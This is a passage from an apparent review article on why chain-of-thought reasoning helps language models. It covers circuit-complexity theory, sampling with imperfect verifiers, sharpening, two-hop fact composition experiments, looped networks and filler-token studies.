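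The theorems also bear on Chollet's idea of a chain of thought as a program. A universal Turing machine reads a program from its input and runs it. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction works for any Turing machine, including a universal one. Some fixed set of weights would therefore let a transformer run any program in its text that finishes in polynomial time, including programs unlike any in its training data. But the construction doesn't provide a way to come up with the program.

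### What the theorems leave open

These theorems describe what a model could do with the best possible choice of weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits apply to every trained model that fits their assumptions, because no choice of weights can exceed them. Their positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. The constructions also idealise the network. For instance, they assume that each position spreads its attention evenly over the items it selects and ignores all others, and they need a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers between layers.

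Learning to use fillers was hard. Pfau and colleagues had to train their model on chains of reasoning that already split the problem into independent parts. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, was not enough.

The negative results also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't settle whether a network can solve a particular problem. A network with 80 layers has room for dozens of rounds of pairwise combining, which could cover any list of cup instructions that anyone would type. If a real model fails at a list of 50, it is probably because training didn't produce the right method. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) warns that a proof of capacity doesn't establish what a trained model has learned, and that a model can fail at a task its design allows.

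### Joining what training text keeps apart

Circuit theory takes the problem as given and assumes a perfect network, so it doesn't cover knowledge. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) offer an explanation based on the training data. A document usually covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital has seen each of these facts many times, but rarely or never together. It can first write down the linking fact, that the capital is Paris, as in the earlier example of Mozart's birthplace.

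In terms of probability, suppose A influences B and B influences C, with no other connection between A and C. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Say all three are yes-or-no facts, B agrees with A 90 percent of the time, and C agrees with B 90 percent of the time. C then agrees with A 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that has seen A with B and B with C can work this out by going through B. If it has never seen A with C, its direct estimate has nothing to go on.

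Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of variables in which training shows only neighbouring pairs. An idealised learner that assumes even odds for anything it hasn't seen estimates distant pairs more accurately by stepping through the variables between them than directly. They call this difference the reasoning gap.

They then trained a small transformer on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training example showed only a cluster of closely connected variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The model's estimates for those pairs were much better when it first generated values for other variables. It did about as well when it chose those variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

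The model's estimates didn't improve when the researchers made it generate the same number of irrelevant variables instead, so longer output alone doesn't explain the benefit. Intermediate steps also gave no real advantage when the training examples showed nearly all the variables at once, or when the clusters didn't match the true connections. In the last case the model never learned reliable links to chain together. The steps thus helped by connecting pieces of knowledge, which is a small case of recombination. They had little to add for pairs of variables that the model had often seen together, because it could estimate those almost perfectly without them. The experiment's world of yes-or-no variables is also far simpler than the text of the internet.

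### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model can carry out a suitable chain but seldom writes one, it can try many times. Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one right answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1 in 1,000, at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds about 63 percent of the time, and at least one of 3,000 attempts succeeds about 95 percent of the time.

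The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average for p can be badly misleading. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of a small Llama model whose attempts at mathematics problems succeed 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. The real figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and ten attempts at those are hardly better than one.

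Generating complete solutions until one is correct becomes impractical as solutions get longer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and a single wrong step ruins the solution. The model then produces a correct solution with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If an evaluator checks only the final answer, the model needs 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 steps. If the evaluator checks each step and the model retries until it passes, each step takes two tries on average, so the whole solution takes an average of 20 tries.

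The gap between checking only at the end and checking each step grows very quickly with the length of the solution. A solution of 100 such steps would take about 10^30 complete chains with checking only at the end, but about 200 individual steps with step-by-step checking. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which a solution of H steps can take 2^H attempts when checked only at the end, even if no single step needs more than about two.

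This is the best theoretical argument for the search Chollet described, in which an evaluator assesses unfinished chains. Majority voting does not provide this saving, because it compares only finished answers. A model that detects its own mistakes as it writes could get much of the same saving within a single chain.

The saving depends on an evaluator that can detect whether an unfinished chain is still on track. The ideal score for a partial solution is the average result the model would get by finishing it. Rohatgi and colleagues note that this is usually intractable to calculate exactly. Developers instead train another network to estimate it, and those estimates are sometimes wrong. Step-by-step search therefore moves much of the difficulty from finding a solution to judging partial ones.

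### When the evaluator makes mistakes

In the earlier problem, 1 answer in 1,000 is right. If the evaluator accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones, then out of 100,000 answers it accepts all 100 right ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only about 9 percent of the accepted answers are therefore right.

More samples can't fix this. Iyengar derives the exact chance of success for a system that draws N answers and submits a random one from those the evaluator accepts. Let a be the probability that an answer is both right and accepted, and s the probability that an answer is accepted at all. Then

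success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the ceiling is a / s. In this example, a is 0.001 and s is about 0.011, which gives the following results.

| Answers drawn | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the submitted one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

The evaluator's mistakes hardly matter when the search draws few samples, but they largely determine the result as the number grows large. For 99 percent of the accepted answers to be right, the evaluator could accept only about 1 in every 100,000 wrong answers. The rarer the right answer, the stricter the evaluator has to be, so a search for very unlikely solutions needs something close to a proof checker.

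A system can also submit the highest-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one. Its accuracy is then limited by the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers.

A second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two evaluators each accept 1 percent of wrong answers independently, requiring both to agree can raise the share of right answers among accepted answers from 9 to 91 percent. If both accept the same wrong answers, the share stays at 9 percent. Real evaluators are often closer to the second case. In one set of mathematics problems that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Iyengar also proves that adding judges to a majority vote can make the accepted answers less reliable.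 This happens when voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

Successes that come only after many attempts are less trustworthy than early ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that, among problems where an answer first passes the check only after N attempts, the expected share of those answers that are wrong rises with N. This is because easy problems are solved early, and the hard ones that remain have many wrong answers for each right one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that when wrong answers also do damage, such as by leaving hidden bugs in accepted code, extra attempts soon do more harm than good.

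Errors can accumulate if a system keeps the results it accepts and trains on them. *NOVA* (2026) shows that when the rate of false acceptances is fixed, invalid results can enter the collection faster than genuine new ones. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the invalid results.

Checking each step reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If an evaluator checks the ten-step solution and accepts every right step and 1 percent of wrong ones, about 99 percent of accepted steps are right, so about 90 percent of finished chains are right throughout. That is ten times the share from checking only final answers with the same error rate. Over 100 steps, though, the share falls to 37 percent.

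Rohatgi and colleagues study this build-up of small errors and propose countering it by letting the search undo earlier steps. Their algorithm moves randomly through a tree of unfinished answers, adding or erasing steps with probabilities based on the evaluator's scores. They prove that for a broad class of evaluator errors, the quality of the result no longer gets worse as answers get longer.

One of their examples shows why going back helps. In it, an evaluator is accurate but one step late, so its score for a chain ignores the latest step. This gives no guidance to a search that only moves forward, because every candidate for the next step has the same score. If the search can erase steps, it can detect a bad step one move later and remove it. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested a trained model at points where it tended to go wrong. The model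 continued correctly from those points 33 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent after going back one token and 79 percent after going back eight.

### What "absent from pretraining" can mean

Given unlimited samples, a pretrained model would eventually write any solution, as noted earlier, so nothing is strictly absent from it. The formula that turns its scores into probabilities raises a fixed number to the power of each score, and the result is always above zero. (Rounding and settings that cut off unlikely tokens can make some of these chances exactly zero, but that is a feature of the software.)

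Whether sampling can reach a solution depends on how small the solution's probability is and how many samples are drawn. A solution is out of reach for a given number of samples if they would almost certainly all miss it. If "almost certainly" means that the chance of success is below 5 percent, then a million samples are too few for any solution with a probability below about 1 in 20 million per sample. This probability is the total for all the texts that solve the problem, since a solution can usually be written in many ways.

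A description of the budget also has to include how the samples are used. The 100-step solution above has a probability of about 10^−30, so no practical amount of plain sampling would find it. A search with a reliable check on every step would find it by sampling about 200 steps from the same model. In this sense, search can reach solutions that pretraining alone doesn't, although every step comes from the pretrained model. The check supplies the missing information, about 1 bit for each step here.

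### Sharpening and its limits

Training can have a similar effect by making good answers more likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known formal account of this process, which they call sharpening, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In their setup, a model improves without outside feedback by using its own confidence to judge its answers. This can't create information the model lacks, so it isn't obvious why it should help.

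Their explanation is that scoring an answer can be much easier than finding it. A model can quickly calculate how probable it considers any given answer, but finding its most probable answer is intractable in the worst case. Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't reliably find it. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60 percent of the time and then continues in one of four equally likely ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 15 percent. The other 40 percent of the time, it starts with "B" and almost always continues in the same way, so that answer has a probability of nearly 40 percent. Choosing token by token would start with "A" and miss the more probable answer.

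Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if, on all but a small fraction ε of prompts, it gives at least 1 − δ of its probability to the answer that the original model considered most likely. They measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the most likely answer)

If that answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on every prompt, C is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and reads off its probabilities needs a number of samples of at least roughly

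C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

where |Π| is the number of models that the learner has to choose among. Apart from the logarithms, the cost grows in proportion to C. A simple method comes close to this limit: draw many answers per prompt, keep the one that the model considers most probable, and train on those. Rare answers are therefore expensive to sharpen, and for long texts C can be astronomically large.

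Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can avoid the theorem's dependence on C if it deliberately explores unfamiliar answers and the family of possible models has enough structure for some answers to be informative about others. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tests a practical version that adds a reward bonus for answers whose internal representations differ from those of the other answers in the batch. The bonus is meant to help on problems that the starting model almost never solves, where ordinary methods stall.

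Unlike this formal setting, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses an automatic check that adds outside information, so training can favour a correct answer over one to which the model merely assigns a high probability. The updated model also generates the next batch of chains, whereas the lower bound assumes that every sample comes from the original model.

Training can compress some kinds of search into the weights but not others. Drawing many answers and choosing the best can be done in parallel, and Huang and colleagues show that a model can learn to give the chosen answer directly. They note that serial computation can't in general be compressed this way, for the reasons Li and colleagues give. A model that has learned to write good chains of reasoning therefore still has to write them out when the problem requires serial computation.

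Sharpening can also greatly raise the chance of solving long problems. Suppose training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50 to 90 percent, using problems where those steps occur in other combinations. On a new ten-step problem, the chance of a fully correct chain rises from about 0.1 percent to 35 percent. On a new 100-step problem, it rises from about 10^−30 to about 1 in 38,000, which makes a correct chain feasible to find with a large number of samples. The pretrained model already got each step right half the time, but no feasible number of samples from it would be likely to include a chain with all 100 steps correct.

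## Experiments on combining separately learned facts

In the simplest test of recombination, a model has learned that A leads to B and that B leads to C, and researchers check whether it can get from A to C. They call each fact a hop and B the bridge. In the earlier example, Mozart is A, Salzburg is the bridge and the river Salzach is C. The two views differ on whether the model has to write down the bridge to get from A to C.

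### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues gave the problem its usual measure in 2022. They asked models of the GPT-3 family questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects that required two facts, and also asked for each fact separately. The models often knew both facts but got the combined question wrong. The compositionality gap is the share of such failures among the questions for which the model knows both facts:

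gap = (both facts right, combined answer wrong) / (both facts right)

The gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion weights. Press and colleagues narrowed it by having the model write out and answer the smaller questions first.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion weights) to 39 percent in the largest (405 billion), with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. Reasoning models, which were allowed up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, had smaller gaps. The gap was 18 percent for o4-mini, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o, and 31 percent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41 percent for the similar DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair also differ in their training, so the written reasoning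 may not account for the whole difference.

Questions about real people and books have another weakness as a test, because a model can get them right without combining facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge inside a small Llama model when it answered correctly. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, so the model seems to have linked the film directly to the year.

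### The two-hop curse

Invented facts avoid this problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of facts, each giving a person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts in a pair never appeared in the same document.

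For 450 of the sets, the training data also included a combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with both a direct answer and a step-by-step one, so the models could learn how to combine facts in general. The test used the other 243 sets.

The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also did well on the combined questions when they could write a sentence such as "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." When they had to name the city immediately, they scored no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities could be checked gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question. An early version of the paper called this failure the two-hop curse.

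Balesni and colleagues found exceptions to the curse when they changed the set-up. Llama 3 8B could answer some of the combined questions directly if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after training on the statement that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20 percent of the combined questions without a chain of thought.

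No text connects an invented woman to the creator of Scala, so those answers show that a language model can combine two facts in one pass, though unreliably. The model knew over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, so it would have scored around 65 percent if it had always combined the facts it knew.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Balesni and colleagues added their facts to models that had finished pretraining, and facts learned that late might be harder to use. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) avoided this possible problem in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by pretraining their own models from scratch. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birthday, a city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer, a city of work, one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's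 friend.

They divided the people into two groups, exposed and held-out. The pretraining text included ordinary biographies of everyone, in five wordings with the facts in different orders. It could also include statements that combined two facts, but only for people in the exposed group. Friends and enemies always belonged to the same group, so a held-out person could not be the bridge in a combined statement either.

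After pretraining, Karmim and colleagues trained each model to answer questions about 75 percent of the exposed people. They tested it on the remaining exposed people and on the held-out group, and the model had to answer in a single pass.

With biographies alone, the models learned the facts but couldn't combine them. They answered 97 percent of single-fact questions about held-out people and about 1 percent of two-hop questions. Practice on two-hop questions raised the score for exposed people to only 8 percent and did not raise it for the others.

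The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text to pretraining. Some used English sentences and others used bare records of the form "person, relation, value". Some named the bridge, for example by giving the friend's name before the friend's birthday, and others left the name out. The table shows five of the nine.

| Text added to pretraining | Exposed, two facts | Held-out, one fact | Held-out, two facts |
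|---|---|---|---|
| Records of single facts | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave it out | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Records that leave it out | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Sentences and records of both kinds | 76% | 82% | 1% |

The models learned to answer most two-hop questions about exposed people, but this ability never generalized to held-out people. Forgetting can't explain this, because the model in the last row still recalled 82 percent of the single facts about held-out people. It should therefore have been able to recall both facts for roughly two thirds of the two-hop questions about them.

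Even the 76 percent may not reflect much combining, because pretraining had included combined statements about the exposed people, and a model could have stored some of the answers whole. The scores on three-hop questions support this suspicion, since they stayed at about 1 percent even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned links between particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

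As the second row shows, reading many statements that spelled out the bridge didn't help the models when they had to answer without writing it. In the cup experiment described earlier, training on intermediate results also didn't help a model that couldn't write them down and read them back.

The experiment didn't test large models or let any model write out its reasoning. Most of the runs used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 design, with 124 million weights, and the largest model had 774 million. A Llama-style network of similar size gave the same pattern. Karmim and colleagues argue that size wouldn't matter, since a bigger network can't make up for missing training examples, but they didn't check this on large models. Because the models had to answer in a single pass, it's also unknown how much written reasoning would have helped.

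### Larger models do some of it in one pass

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for the same ability in 64 models that he pretrained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. His test puts all the facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall any. Three sentences give three people's birth years. Three more each state that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then complete a sentence with the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33 percent of the time.

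Almost every model stayed close to that level, even though all of them scored at least 99 percent when the prompt stated the year directly. The exceptions were the largest transformers, with 8 billion weights, which reached about 50 percent. A model would get that score by working out a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. When Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences, most of this advantage disappeared.

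He thinks larger models may well learn the skill. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, give one reason to expect this. They too found that language models tend to guess at random on two-hop problems when the prompt contains distracting statements. But when they trained a three-layer transformer only on such problems, it guessed for a long time and then suddenly reached 100 percent accuracy. A transformer's design therefore allows it to combine facts from a prompt, even if ordinary pretraining teaches the skill slowly.

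The best evidence on large models comes from Greenblatt (2026), *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, which uses questions that link real but unrelated facts through a number. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few if any documents would contain that connection, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5 percent.

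Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 46 percent of the two-hop questions and 18 percent of the three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 17 and 5 percent. GPT-4, a much older model, got about 10 and 4 percent with its best-performing prompt. Filler tokens raised the newer models' scores further. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

The Gemini scores are somewhat uncertain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply, limited its length and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. He thought there was a little under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results.

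Greenblatt also asked models to add two numerical facts, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 87 percent of these sums right, compared with 46 percent of two-hop questions. The network can look up both facts in a sum at the same time, but in a two-hop question it needs the first fact before it can start looking up the second.

These results count against any claim that a network can't combine separate facts in one pass. They also fit the extra-computation view, on which the ability should grow with better training. The models are now about a year old, and Greenblatt expected further improvement. Still, written reasoning made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 got 97 percent of the questions right when it could reason in writing, including more than 95 percent of the four-hop questions that no model could answer directly.

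### Why the second fact is out of reach

A network has to look up the two facts in order. Suppose it stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 but doesn't identify Russ's spouse as Hay until layer 20. By then it has already passed layer 10. Writing "Hay" solves this because the next pass starts again from the first layer.

A network could get around this by storing each fact twice, once in early layers and again in later ones. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, measured how much information networks could store and found evidence that they need two copies to answer directly. With a chain of thought, one copy was enough. By the same logic, each further hop would require another copy for direct answers, but not for a chain of thought.

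The depth at which facts are stored doesn't fully explain the failure. Facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time, so if order were the only problem, Balesni and colleagues' models would have scored around 50 percent instead of chance. The researchers also forced the right order by training the first fact of each pair only into early layers and the second only into later ones, but the models still failed. Training models to represent the spouse in a middle layer worked for the training questions but not for new ones.

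They suspected that the bridge was in the wrong form. A network learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it receives "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal pattern that makes the network output a name may be useless for looking up facts about that name. Once the network writes the name, it can use the name as an input.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for a related explanation in a small eight-layer network. They trained it on 40,000 made-up facts and many two-hop combinations of them, but excluded 5 percent of the facts from all combinations. The network later learned to use the excluded facts as the first hop, but never as the second.

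The reason seems to be what the upper layers learn. On a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output token. On a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up a fact themselves, and they have not been trained to do this with facts that never appeared as a second hop. The researchers tested this explanation by training the upper layers on the kept-out facts in the network's internal form. The network then did much better on combinations it had failed before, although it had seen no new two-hop examples.

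This pattern may also explain why Balesni and colleagues' model could connect a fictional woman to the creator of Scala. The first fact, her favourite language, was new, but the second, who created Scala, was well known, and pretraining text had probably used it in many combinations. In Karmim and colleagues' held-out group, neither fact had been part of a combination. Earlier use in combinations may therefore matter mainly for the second fact, in which case large models would do fairly well on famous people and common facts but poorly on new or obscure ones.

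### Networks that run their layers twice

If the layers holding the second fact have already run, one remedy is to run them again. A looped network passes its internal state through the same layers two or more times before it produces a token. It needs only one copy of each fact, but its layers must handle both ordinary input and the network's intermediate results.

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their network so that the same four layers ran twice. When only the second fact had not appeared in a combination during training, accuracy rose from near chance to 97 percent. When neither fact had, it rose to 84 percent. On sentences made from a large database of real facts, the looped network scored 79 percent in the first case and 66 percent in the second. Looping the layers can therefore repair much of the failure without written reasoning.

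The repair is fragile. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a plain looped network on a similar task with far fewer two-hop examples. It answered no more than 1.2 percent of the questions whose bridge had never been used as a bridge in training. In their own design, Baton, the network predicts the bridge between the two runs, converts the prediction into the same form as its word inputs, and makes it available to the second run. Two of the three versions of Baton answered almost every question when training rewarded only the final answer.

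Language models, however, learn to predict every token. When trained this way, the best version of Baton reached an average peak accuracy of 78 percent and then got worse, although it still remembered both facts. In some runs, accuracy ended as low as 14 percent. The researchers traced the decline to the second hop.

Baton does internally much of what a chain of thought does in writing. An ordinary transformer gets the same effect, without a change in design, by writing down the bridge between the facts.

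### One short chain is enough

Balesni and colleagues' experiment is the clearest support here for part of Chollet's argument. The models had stored both facts, but their direct answers were no better than chance. With the same weights, they could combine the facts after writing a few words. For these facts, then, written reasoning did more than make an existing ability more reliable.

But the model wrote only one short sentence, and did not search over alternative chains or use an evaluator to choose between them. The benefit came from naming the bridge and reading it back, which supports Chollet's claim about recombination but not his claim that recombination needs a guided search.

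A model can also use both written and unwritten steps to combine facts. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that can make two hops per written step could, in principle, reason twice as deeply with a chain of the same length. Better networks might therefore skip the easy steps and write down only the harder ones.

Two-hop questions are also unusually easy to plan, because wording such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" makes clear which facts to look up and in what order. Karmim and colleagues' invented people have eight recorded facts each. If a problem required three such facts in a row and its wording didn't indicate which ones, there would be 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences. A model might recognise the right one at once, but if it had to try several, search could help.

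Choosing the steps can be difficult even when a question implies them. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model two documents, often in different languages, and a question that needed both. In some cases, the model answered each half of the question correctly but got the whole question wrong. Telling it to think step by step fixed only part of the problem. Giving it the two halves as separate questions, in order, raised its average score on these failures from 7 to 40 percent, measured by word overlap with the correct answer.

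## Experiments on whether the words matter or only the extra computation

In the two-hop experiments, a model that first wrote "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in" could then name the right city. Those words state the linking fact, but they also give the network about a dozen more forward passes before it answers. Those passes alone might explain some of the benefit. To separate the two effects, researchers vary the amount of text while keeping the reasoning the same, or replace the reasoning with other text of similar length.

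### The same plan in more words

Directly comparing long and short chains is misleading because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly. To avoid this problem, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, had 25 models answer the same questions many times. They then paired chains in which the same model followed the same plan, but one chain was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched from copies with the numbers hidden.

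On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the extra length made almost no difference to most reasoning models. Across 13 of them, accuracy was 0.5 percentage points lower with the longer chain, with a margin of error of about 0.5 points. The exceptions were five R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's chains. They gained about 2 points. Models without reasoning training showed no clear gain on MATH-500, although two gained 5 and 8 points on easier school problems.

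Wang and Reid also had a language model label what the extra text in each longer chain did, without telling it which answers were right. They compared longer chains that succeeded where their shorter partners failed with longer chains that failed where their shorter partners succeeded. Elaborating or restating a step was no more common in the successful chains. Checking a result was more common in them, both for R1-Distill and the other reasoning models. This is only a correlation, since a model might check more when its reasoning is already correct.

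The comparison covers extra words within a plan the model has already chosen. It doesn't show that the model could do without the chain of reasoning, and it doesn't measure any benefit from dropping one plan and trying another.

### Chains with the content removed

In a second set of tests, Wang and Reid rewrote chains instead of sampling them. In one problem, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. The short version of the chain is three lines of arithmetic, and the long version describes the same three steps in full sentences. The researchers gave a model one version, with the numbers hidden so that it couldn't copy the answer, and asked it to finish.

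The longer version usually raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. In a stricter test that blanked out every number, the gap between the versions was typically about three times as large. The short chain was then little more than "blank plus blank equals blank", while the long one still showed that toys were bought, given away and doubled. Words can therefore carry useful information that isn't in the numbers. Wang and Reid treat this test as a stress test, and it exaggerates the words' normal importance because blanking the numbers destroys nearly everything in the short version.

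A separate experiment left the numbers visible and compared reasoning directly with padding. The researchers took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, cut off the last step and gave them to six models. A chain of reasoning of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over an immediate answer. Padding that chain to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points, while 139 words of reasoning gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded chain. Mistral-7B, the model that gained most from padding, gained about 5 points from it and 30 from the longer reasoning.

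The models' accuracy also depended on the content of the chains. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points. However, the models were given all of these chains, and they may use reasoning they generate themselves differently.

Much of the wording in a chain of reasoning can be removed if the intermediate results are kept. Wang and Reid shortened models' own chains from about 300 words to 27 and found no measurable loss in performance on 300 problems. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) deletes everything except numbers and symbols, again with little loss in performance. It also replaces each written number with one special token. A model trained this way did better at multiplying two five-digit numbers than one trained on ordinary chains, but worse on another task with larger numbers.

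*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that cutting a piece from the middle of a long reasoning chain changes the answer less than cutting one from the beginning or end. A long chain can thus contain a good deal of text that hardly affects the answer.

### Filler tokens in newer models

The best evidence that extra computation alone can help comes from models that improve when they get filler tokens instead of written reasoning. Models released before 2024 didn't seem to benefit from filler tokens. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a 2023 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 from text such as "a b c d e" before the answer. Pfau and colleagues warned that this result might not hold for larger models.

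In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent right, and 51 percent when the numbers 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt. The table also includes his two-hop and three-hop questions and a task from *Reading Between the Dots* in which the model solves a short system of equations.

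| Model | Task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition problems | 45% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two-hop questions | 17% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two-hop questions | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three-hop questions | 18% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | System of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18% | 36% |

The choice of filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5. Dots, counting and 300 words of fake Latin all brought it to 50 or 51 percent, as did repeating the problem. The benefit therefore doesn't come from anything the filler means. (The Gemini scores carry the earlier caveat that users can't switch off that model's reasoning.)

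Many models still gain nothing from filler. On generated arithmetic problems, it made no significant difference to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, and very long filler often lowered scores. Greenblatt's results suggest that a model has to be fairly capable before it can use the extra positions.

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found nearly the opposite among small open models. The smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, gained up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions, and larger ones gained less. But the best character varied between tests. For the smallest model, it was a full stop on one set of questions and a line break on the other. Such differences could come from sensitivity to prompt format, so these gains are weaker evidence of extra computation.

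Even where filler clearly improves accuracy, written reasoning usually improves it far more. Opus 4.5 solved 91 percent of the competition problems when it could reason in up to 12,000 tokens, so the gain from filler was about an eighth of the gain from reasoning.

### What the network does at the filler positions

Filler dots could raise a model's score without the network calculating anything at the dots, since they might make the prompt look more like one that precedes a correct answer. *Reading Between the Dots* tests this possibility by moving internal states from one run of a model to another.

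One of its tasks is to compute sums such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The researchers paired questions that add the same number to different facts, and put 100 dots after each question. They then copied the network's stored internal states from the first question's run into the second's, only at the dots. If the network did nothing useful at the dots, this should not have moved the second answer towards the first.

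After the transplant, the first question's answer typically ranked about 11th among the tokens the model might produce for the second question, up from about 96th before. The model gave that answer outright 13 percent of the time. The method also worked for the systems of equations, where the network has to calculate a value instead of recalling it, but there the model gave the first problem's answer only 6 percent of the time.

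For sums of two facts, the researchers could also locate each fact in the network. The first usually appeared at early dots and the second at later ones, while the sum appeared in the upper layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were often present but the sum was missing. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact was easiest to read produced 93 percent of the effect of transplanting all positions. This is strong evidence that the network stores and uses intermediate results at positions whose visible text is meaningless.

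The study also compared dots with written reasoning on the systems of equations. With dots, the successive values appeared at higher and higher layers, in the same order as when the model answered at once, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The runs with dots thus resembled a single ordinary pass with more parallel computation, which fits the theory that filler doesn't let a model carry out a longer sequence of steps. However, this comparison rests on average patterns from a single task, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that the two methods use different algorithms.

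### Training on chains from the wrong problem

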